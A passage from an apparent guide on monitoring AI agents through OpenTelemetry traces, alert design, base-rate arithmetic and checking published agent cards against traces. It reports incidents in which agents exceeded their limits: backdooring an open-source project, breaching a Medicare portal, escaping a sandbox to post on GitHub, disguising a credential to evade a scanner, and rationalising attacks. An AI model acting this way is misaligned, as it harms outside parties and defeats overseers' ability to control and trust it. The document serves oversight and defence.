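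Other spans arrive even later. A command that runs for an hour produces no finished span until it ends. The `invoke_agent` span arrives last, so a rule that depends on the run's final status can't stop the run. A Collector that holds spans for tail sampling adds more delay, so a live monitor should receive its copy before the sampling step. OpenTelemetry's libraries can also run a company's code when a span starts, which lets a monitor detect a long command while it is still running.

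Either a rule in ordinary code or a language model then scores the span. The rule takes milliseconds and gives the same answer every time. The model takes seconds and costs money, but it can judge text. Either way, the company sets a threshold for raising an alert, and a lower threshold catches more harm but also causes more false alarms.

The reviewer needs an alert with enough detail to make a decision. An alert that reads "second €480 refund on the same booking, 12 seconds ago" and includes the span's ID and the name of the agent's owner takes a minute to check, while "Anomaly score 0.83" requires an investigation. The reviewer also needs the authority to stop a run on suspicion. OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to the right test two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the test continued.

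The company needs a gate instead of an alert for actions that finish in seconds and are hard to undo. For example, the harness could hold any refund call that follows a timed-out one until an employee approves it. Gates make the customer wait, so they suit only a few kinds of action. Alerts work for harm that builds up over minutes or hours.

### Alerts with and without content

Many useful alerts don't need the text of a run.

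| Alert | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| A refund call follows one that timed out | Span names, order and error type |
| A run passes 100 model calls | A count |
| An agent uses a tool it has never used before | Tool names, and a list from earlier runs |
| A test machine connects to an anonymity network | Network records from outside the agent |
| A refund exceeds €500 | One tool argument |
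| Two refunds name the same booking | One tool argument, or a code computed from it |
| A reply includes another customer's details | The text of the reply |
| A fetched invoice contains instructions to the agent | The text of the tool result |
| Several permitted steps add up to a forbidden one | Usually the whole transcript |

The rules that use only names, counts and network records take little compute and work while content capture is off. They flag unusual behavior, which may be harmless, and miss harm that looks ordinary, such as a refund to the wrong customer. For the two rules that each need a single argument, the company can record the amount and a coded booking number as separate attributes without recording the customer's messages.

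OpenAI is trying another compromise for customers who choose zero data retention. Willing (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, software reviews the content automatically, and the customer controls the encrypted storage. When the software raises an alert, the customer receives all of it, while OpenAI sees only the category and severity unless the customer shares more. Someone at the customer's company therefore has to read the alerts, because OpenAI's staff can't tell from the category and severity alone whether an alert is false.

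### How many alerts are real

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, 10 of which do harm. A detector catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It raises 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so roughly one alert in 23 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to read, reading them all takes about 35 hours, a day's work for more than four people.

Most of the detector's alerts are false because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, not because the detector is bad. If only one run a day did harm, about one alert in 220 would be real, and a reviewer who had dismissed the previous 200 might well dismiss that one too.

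The company can score only the runs that include a consequential action, such as one that moves money, changes a record or sends data outside the company. Suppose 500 runs a day include such an action, and 8 of the 10 harmful runs are among them. The last row of the table adds a stricter threshold for all other runs, which catches half of the harmful runs and flags one harmless run in 1,000.

| Runs scored | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful runs missed |
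|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 9 | 200 | 1 in 23 | 1 |
| The 500 with a consequential action | 7.2 | 9.8 | About 2 in 5 | 2.8 |
| Those 500, and the rest at the stricter threshold | 8.2 | 19.3 | About 3 in 10 | 1.8 |

Scoring only the 500 cuts the reading to less than three hours a day but misses nearly three harmful runs instead of one. The mixed arrangement takes about four and a half hours and is probably the better choice for most companies. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the table assumes the detector is equally accurate on every kind of run. A harmless refund looks more like a harmful refund than a question about opening hours does, so the false-alarm rate on the 500 could be well above 2%.

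The number of false alerts also depends on whether the 2% applies to each run or each step. If the detector scores each of the eight spans in a run separately and its errors are independent, it would flag about 15% of harmless runs, or nearly 1,500 a day. A harmless run with 200 steps would have a 98% chance of at least one false alert. Long runs therefore need a score for the whole run or a much lower error rate per step.

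### An hour and 84 days

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are often described as a quick response and a slow one. Most of the difference is real, but some of it arises because the response times are measured from different starting points.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated corporate networks, with open internet access. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. The monitoring did not rely on the agent's text to raise the alert, but staff used the transcript to understand the traffic. They began reading it within minutes and found that an agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute terminated every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

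However, the agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, and one had spent 34 hours on its attempt, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Until the alert, the main protection was a human reviewer on the project, who refused the code. AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the test could have caught it sooner. The alert also depended on the agent choosing to use Tor. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs only by reviewing them all afterwards with automated scans and expert readers. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

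In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines during training and evaluation. It gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that the access happened on 18 June, and that OpenAI discovered it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the access in a review of old runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. The run had already ended by then, so it could not be stopped.

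| Event | UK test | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent begins unauthorised actions | 25 July | 18 June |
| Operator notices | 28 July | By 12 August |
| Operator stops the runs | Within an hour of the alert | Too late to stop anything |
| Outside party hears | GitHub, before AISI published its report | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September |

The hour in the UK case is the time from alert to containment, while the 84 days in the Australian case are the time from intrusion to notification. The operator noticed about three days after the first unauthorised action in the UK case, and up to 55 days after it in the Australian one. Part of that gap reflects scale, since AISI had 122 runs to watch and OpenAI's review covered billions.

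Better monitoring couldn't have shortened the remaining 29 days, because OpenAI already knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from emails that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. Its email reached a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public at 2:42 on the morning of 10 September, and staff first saw it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. (In Australian time the intrusion took place early on 19 June, so by the clock the gap was just under 83 days.)

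OpenAI's account of its own records also changed. Its security team wrote in the email that the review had found no evidence of access to credentials. In a later statement, reported by IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to replace its credentials.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the intrusion and for its handling of it. Government systems had also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has since accepted a recommendation to make companies report harm caused by AI within a fixed time, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*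 says the length of that period is still unclear.

### What developers monitor

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't caught. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and published them on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked a command because it contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential and got it past the scanner. A check that looks at each action separately can pass every step of such a sequence.

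OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that assesses the whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent has done so far in the session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the work should continue. The user knows the task but is also the person who most wants it finished, so a company whose agents can harm outsiders should send some alerts to somebody else.

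To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that they caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and that all the actions they missed were of low severity. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. The low severity rating seems generous here, since the timeout was luck.

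OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's detection rate, its false-alarm rate or the share of sessions it covers, so nobody outside the company can repeat the alert calculation for it. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt users less. The post concerns internal use of the model, whereas the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running in training or evaluation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made monitoring one of the four parts of its plan to prevent another such attack.

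Anthropic and OpenAI use filters to block dangerous cyber requests, as one layer of monitoring. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ran its tests with these filters off to measure the models' full ability, so they covered none of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 or the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer's figure for coverage of its public products may therefore give no information about the runs where an agent has the fewest limits.

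Some monitors also read the model's recorded reasoning, which can leave out the real reason for an action. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Even readable reasoning may mislead a monitor. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the UK test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the stated reason would let the attack through, so it should score the action regardless of the reasoning given for it.

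### The objection that nobody reads the records

A company can record every run without overseeing any of them. One objection is that stored traces can then be worse than having none, because managers, auditors and customers assume that somebody is watching. OpenAI's experience supports this. It had data on the June intrusion for almost two months before anyone found the intrusion in it, and it started looking only after a different attack came to light.

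The amount of data makes the problem hard to fix by effort alone. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes, which would take one person 66 million years of reading without a break. The company uses AI to search the data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Even so, the review found an intrusion into a New South Wales government website, also from June, only after the Medicare case became public. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* reports that OpenAI blamed the volume of data for the delay.

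Still, records can be read late only if they exist. Services Australia's own systems hadn't raised the alarm, so without OpenAI's records the agency might never have learned of the intrusion. The same review has led OpenAI to contact more than 100 organisations, though TechCentral.ie notes that a notification doesn't confirm a compromise. AISI could also go back through about 40,000 earlier transcripts after its incident, according to iTnews.

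The reply justifies keeping records, but it doesn't show that an organisation with records is overseeing its agents. To support that claim, a company should be able to give separate figures for the share of runs it records, the share it scores while they are running, the share of alerts that a person opens, and the usual time from a flagged action to a stopped run. A company that says only "We trace 100% of runs" has given just the first figure.

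The travel company could check the rest with a drill. It could have its agent attempt a forbidden refund against a test copy of the payment service when few staff are working, without warning the reviewers, and time how long the run continues. If the run finishes before anyone opens the alert, the company can repeat the drill with a gate on the refund tool.

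## Checking a card against the traces

A drill tests one safeguard at one moment. Companies also make lasting claims about their agents in the cards they publish, and traces can show whether some of those claims hold in daily use. To test a card, a company splits it into claims, picks the ones its traces can test, and decides which runs to include. It then finds and counts the violations in those runs and reports how uncertain the result is.

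Suppose that after the double refund, the travel company lowers the amount its agent may refund without approval from €500 to €100. It publishes a card for the new version, 2.1, with the claim that the agent asks an employee for approval before every refund above €100.

### Splitting the card into claims

A claim such as "the agent handles refunds safely under human oversight" is too vague to test, because nobody has decided what would count as a failure. The table lists more precise claims the company might make in its card.

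| Claim | Can traces test it? | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for approval before every refund above €100 | Yes | Refund amounts and approval records |
| The agent uses only its booking, refund and messaging tools | Yes, for tools that produce spans | Tool names, and network records for everything else |
| The agent runs on a named model | Mostly | The name of the model that responded |
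| The agent never gives one customer another customer's details | Partly | The text of replies, and someone to judge them |
| The agent resists instructions hidden in customers' documents | Only for attacks that happened | Staged attacks |
| The company doesn't intend the agent for legal advice | No | Traces can show only whether customers ask for it |

*TRUSS* (2026) shows one way to test claims one at a time. It describes a system that generates and tests skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The system runs a skill in a sandbox, checks each of its stated functions and safety properties separately, and stores each conclusion with a reference to the part of the trace that supports it. A function passes only if the observed result is correct and the agent's report of having finished agrees with it. Readers can use the references to look up the evidence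 and disagree with a conclusion. But the scenarios are artificial, and the travel company wants to know what happens with real customers.

A reader can test some claims before the agent runs. *CatchBench* (2026), which compares what testers can catch before, during and after a run, includes a check of whether an agent's declared capabilities exceed what its task requires. If the refund agent's card listed a tool for editing employees' records, a reader could object without seeing a trace.

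### Finding the runs that belong to the card

A refund by version 2.0 can't violate the card for version 2.1, so the company first has to select the runs the card covers. It can do this mostly by the agent's ID and version, if the application filled them in. The name of the model that responded shows whether the provider changed the model during the period. The tool definitions show whether someone gave the agent new abilities without revising the card, but a trace includes them only if someone has opted in to recording them.

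The cards don't always contain the details needed for matching either. An A2A agent card has a version but no model or tool list, and a system card covers a model and usually not the company's agent. The company therefore needs its own record of the model, instructions and tools that make up version 2.1. It also needs dated copies of the A2A card, since an operator can revise it at any time.

Someone who edits a prompt can easily forget to update the version label. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a more reliable link, in which every logged event includes a hash of the contract that set the terms of the task. The travel company could write a single hash of the card, the instructions and the tool list on each `invoke_agent` span. Two runs with different hashes would then have different configurations, even if both had the label 2.1. This would catch a forgotten label but wouldn't stop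 the company from recording a false hash, because its own program writes it.

### Defining a violation and writing the query

The company should define a violation before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose a definition that excludes awkward cases. For example, an agent that pays €180 as two refunds of €90 never exceeds €100 in one call. A refund call that timed out may still have moved money. An employee may have approved €120 for a refund that turned out to be €210. Suppose the company decides to apply the limit to each call, count calls that timed out, require approval of the exact amount, and search for split refunds separately.

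It also needs a record of each approval, but OpenTelemetry's conventions have no attribute for this. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a trace format that labels each tool call to show whether the gate admitted it, denied it, or passed it to a person who approved or denied it. Recording refusals is useful too. In *MAS-Lab* (2026), a framework for testing systems of several agents, the trace includes the policy decision that stopped a tool call, so a reader can tell a stopped call from one whose record went missing.

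With the amounts and approvals in a database, the query is short:

```sql
SELECT r.span_id
FROM refund_calls AS r
WHERE r.agent_id = 'refund-desk'
  AND r.agent_version = '2.1'
  AND r.amount_eur > 100
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM approvals AS a
    WHERE a.request_key = r.request_key
      AND a.decision = 'approved'
      AND a.amount_eur = r.amount_eur
      AND a.decided_at < r.started_at);
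```

The query returns every refund call above €100 that no employee approved beforehand. If the agent's program creates the request key before it asks for approval, one approval covers only one call, so a repeated refund would show up as a violation. Without the `NOT EXISTS` part, the query returns all eligible refunds, which the company needs for its count.

An empty result can be misleading. If the instrumentation failed to record a call's amount, the condition `amount_eur > 100` isn't true for that call, which silently drops out of both counts. The company has to count calls without an amount separately. It should also add an unapproved refund to a copy of the data and check that the query finds it.

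### What 300 clean refunds show

Suppose the payment service's log lists 2,000 refunds above €100 that version 2.1 made in March. The query can cover all of them in seconds, but it can't establish whether an approval was genuine. To check that, a person has to confirm that the approver was an employee authorized to approve refunds, and look at what the approver saw. The company draws 300 of the 2,000 at random, checks each by hand, and finds no violation.

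If the true rate of violations were *p*, the chance of finding none in 300 refunds would be (1 − *p*)^300. At a rate of 1%, that chance is 4.9%, and it is smaller at higher rates. The company can therefore report with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases, here 3/300, gives nearly the same limit. With 30 clean refunds the limit would be about 10%, and with 3,000 it would be about 0.1%.

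This result doesn't prove the claim, which was about every refund. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 20 unapproved refunds a month. A single violation would disprove the claim, although the rate could still be low. With one violation in 300, the upper limit rises only to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that no refunds are missing from the records. The company should therefore draw its sample from the payment service's log and then look for the matching traces. If it had started from the traces, it might have found 300 clean refunds when the payment service had paid 330. If all 30 missing refunds lacked approval, the true rate would be 9%. Agents that can run scripts are especially likely to leave such gaps because, as *AgentSpy* (2026) points out, their own records show only the command that started the script.

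The 300 refunds also have to be typical of those the company wants to describe. A random sample from March represents March, but not the agent's next version or a holiday season with temporary staff. Suppose the provider changed the model in mid-March, so that 180 of the sampled refunds came from the old model and 120 from the new one. The separate limits would be about 1.7% for the old model and 2.5% for the new one.

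Whether the model matters depends on how the company enforces approval. If the agent's instructions only tell it to ask, a new model may ask less often, so the company should test each model separately. If ordinary code blocks the payment until an approval arrives, a few direct tests of that code are better evidence than 300 traces. The traces are then useful for checking that the block was on and that nobody got around it.

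The report should give the conditions as well as the percentage, for example: "We drew 300 refunds at random from the 2,000 above €100 that the payment service recorded for version 2.1 in March. All 300 had a matching trace and a prior approval for the same amount. The rate of unapproved refunds in March was below about 1%, with 95% confidence." Even this doesn't show that the approvals were useful. If employees had approved each of the 300 within two seconds, the claim in the card would be true, but a customer who read it as a promise of careful review would be misled.

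### A claim that traces can't test

The company might also claim that its agent resists instructions hidden in customers' documents. Suppose none of the 200,000 runs in March contained such an attack. With zero eligible runs, the clean record provides no information about the claim, because an agent that obeys every hidden instruction would have produced the same traces.

A few real attacks wouldn't help much. If the traces contained 12 attempts and the agent resisted all of them, the success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 22%. The next attacker may also use a better method. The company knows about only the attempts it detected, and the most successful attacks may have gone unnoticed.

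The company has to create the missing cases by attacking a test copy of the agent. Traces of those runs are good evidence of how the agent handled each staged attack. The card should include the results, with the number and kinds of attacks, because customers need this information before a real attack.

### Cards or traces for each use

The best argument for cards is that traces don't show what a company has promised. The trace of an unapproved €480 refund looks the same whether the company allows such refunds or forbids them, so it is evidence of a violation only when compared with a published limit. A card also publicly commits the company to a set of intended and forbidden uses. A customer can compare two companies' cards in an afternoon, before either agent handles the customer's money, though vague claims and differing tests often make the comparison poor.

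The best argument for traces is that they can show that a company is wrong about its own agent. A company can change the model, prompt and tools without updating the card, but each new trace records what the current agent did. Traces also reveal changes that don't show up in test scores. *CatchBench* cites an audit by Zhou and colleagues that compared runs with and without a skill on 49 software tasks. The audit found 522 effects on the agents' behaviour, but the share of tasks passed moved by only 0.3 percentage points, so a card that reported only the pass rate would have missed almost all of these effects. However, traces are usually private, they omit whatever the instrumentation missed, and reading them takes expensive staff or a model that makes mistakes.

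Which record is more useful for accountability depends on what the parties dispute. If the travel company denies that its agent paid a refund without approval, the traces and the payment log matter most. If it admits the payment but argues that no approval was necessary, the card matters most. Customers rarely have access to the traces, so the card may be the only document they can quote in a complaint. A company can weaken such complaints by making only vague claims in the card.

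Traces are far better than cards for incident analysis because the investigator wants to know about particular runs. A card can still help the investigator decide where to look, for instance by listing a known weakness or a tool that the agent shouldn't have had.

People overseeing a running agent need live records to see what it is doing, but they can turn the card's limits into alerts and gates. A buyer still deciding whether to give an agent any access to the payment system has no traces of its own and depends on the card, unless the seller agrees to a trial with full records.

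### What developers disclose about their agents

The argument for cards assumes that developers publish informative ones. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed check of this assumption. It documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. Staufer, Feng and colleagues chose these from 95 candidates, mainly by autonomy, public interest and the developer's importance, according to the index's *Further Details*.

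Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public information, and a second annotator reviewed each entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but only 23% responded, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Fields with no public information | 227 of 1,350 |
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |
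| Agents with no published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on outside testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with published results on capability tests | 9 of 30 |
| Agents with an agent-specific system card | 4 of 30 |

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 empty fields in an earlier version of the index, before a revision raised the total. The share of empty safety fields was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. The researchers searched for safety documents in English and Mandarin, and a company may run tests that it doesn't publish, so an empty field doesn't mean that no safety testing was done.

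The count of four agent-specific system cards may be too high. The main findings list ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but a case study in the same paper counts only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The sample entry for Claude Code refers readers to the system card of Opus 4.5, a model that Claude Code can use. A test of the model alone may miss what the agent's tools, memory and permissions add.

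The first index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about capabilities and little about safety. The two indexes' figures aren't comparable, because the researchers kept only nine fields unchanged and chose the agents differently.

Staufer and colleagues asked about activity records only to learn how users can see what an agent does. Of the 30 agents, 10 offer detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and another six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many business platforms, the public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs. No field in the index covers how long a company keeps its logs, whether it protects them against changes, or whether an outside auditor can read them. The researchers didn't run experiments on the agents or examine their logs, so the index measures how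 much developers disclose and can't show whether the disclosures are true.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that signed each web request, which lets a website confirm where the request came from. Six others used browser identifiers resembling those of ordinary Chrome users, which makes their visits harder to tell from a person's.

### Turning traces into evidence of compliance

Several projects try to close the gap between what companies publish and what their agents do. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that collects OpenTelemetry spans and turns them into material for an audit. Employees register each agent with its purpose and risk level, review flagged runs and record incidents. The platform combines these records with the run history and policy settings in an "evidence package", a single file with a SHA-256 hash. An optional module tags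 each record with the relevant articles of the EU AI Act.

The example is an invented loan-approval assistant, which the developer declares high-risk when the program starts. One check blocks requests meant to manipulate the model, and another removes personal details such as email addresses. The platform then records the model call, hashes its input and output, and stores a reviewer's decision with the trace.

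Traccia's most useful feature for testing a card is its check for missing safeguards. It looks for spans that show a safeguard running, signals from the model's provider such as a content filter, and telltale keywords in tool errors. If an agent calls a model or uses tools without a matching safeguard, Traccia flags the gap. A company that claims to screen every request could use this to find any runs that were not screened. Naik and colleagues contrast this check with governance products that rely on companies' answers to questionnaires. The keyword matching is bound to make some mistakes, and a span can show that a safeguard ran but not whether it caught anything.

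An outsider can't verify much from the package alone. Its hash confirms only that the file hasn't changed since export, so the company could have left out a run beforehand, or edited a record if no outside party holds an earlier hash. The company also chooses the risk level. An article tag shows which duty a record concerns, but not that the company has met it.

Two design choices could make a later audit harder. By default, the software lets spans nest only ten levels deep, so a long chain of agents calling other agents could lose its deepest steps. The platform also stores governance records separately from the raw traces, and it deletes the traces on a schedule set by the customer's billing plan. An auditor may therefore find a reviewer's approval after the trace needed to check it has been deleted.

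Naik and colleagues, who work at Algen.AI, made the comparison of Traccia with eight other products themselves, and it favours Traccia on most governance measures. They published code for the loan example, so outsiders can reproduce it, but they report no outside audit and no results from use at a real company.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a more modest approach, an "Auditability Card" with six questions for anyone who releases an agent or a framework. Frameworks would fill in part of it from their own settings, including which phases of a run they log and how well they protect the log. A customer who runs the framework could compare those answers with its actual settings. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the customer would again have to trust the developer. A buyer could at least learn from the card whether useful records should exist, which the AI Agent Index doesn't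 cover.

### Publishing summaries of real use

A developer can also publish statistics from real runs without releasing the runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's API, which the company analysed with its own privacy-preserving tool. According to CFA UK, which reposted the findings, new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of independent work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

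The AI Agent Index entry for Claude Code records that it asks for permission before it runs commands or edits files, and that users can turn on automatic approval. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who relied on the first might assume that people approve most actions. The entry doesn't show how often experienced users turn on automatic approval, but the published figures do.

Outsiders can't check the figures, however. Anthropic chose the questions, ran the analysis and holds the data. A customer could compare the figures with traces of its own sessions, but its habits might not be typical.

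A similar problem affects *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), a paper on controlling agents at runtime. It publishes overall results but withholds the test scenarios, the exact policy thresholds and the weights behind its scores. The stated aim is to let readers inspect the technical claim without showing them how to build the system. The results can be reproduced only within the project's own implementation, so outsiders can inspect the argument but can't recompute the numbers.

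| Publication | What outsiders receive | What they can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | The operator's description of the agent | Who published it |
| Signed web requests, as in ChatGPT Agent | A signature on each request | That a request came from that agent |
| Traccia's evidence package | A file of records, if the company shares it | That the file hasn't changed since export |
| Auditability Card | Answers about logging | The settings, if they run the software themselves |
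| Anthropic's usage figures | Percentages and durations | Little beyond their own sessions |

*We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes a system that screens A2A agent cards for deceptive content before another agent relies on them. According to the paper, a card with a valid signature may still contain deceptive claims, and an agent with a harmless card may misbehave once it starts work. The screening ends before then, and the paper leaves comparing behaviour with advertised capabilities to future research.

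### A summary that outsiders could check

The travel company could do better than most of these publications without releasing customers' messages. Each month, it could publish its definition of a violation, the query, the number of refunds above €100, and the number without approval or without a matching trace. Before publishing, it would give an outside auditor a hash of the month's records. The auditor would get the list of refunds directly from the payment service and choose 300 at random for the company to document. If all 300 had genuine approvals, the 1% limit would no longer depend on the company's choice of cases, though it would still depend on the auditor being able to tell genuine approvals from any the company had added before handing over the hash.

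Even a summary can expose individuals if the group is small. If only two employees approved refunds at night, a figure for night-time approvals would reveal a lot about each of them. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a paper on records of coding agents, proposes a minimum group size so that no published figure describes a single person. It also recommends limiting how long companies keep raw transcripts and banning the use of these measures to rank individual employees.

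When publishing is voluntary, companies are also more likely to publish good results than bad ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on an Australian government site, notes that real-world data on agent failures remains scarce and predicts that concern for reputation will keep companies from reporting them. A company that found no violations in March and 14 in April might publish only the March figure. The travel company can reduce this risk by committing in the card to publish the result on a fixed date every month, whatever it is. If a report were missing, anyone could then see that the company had broken its commitment.
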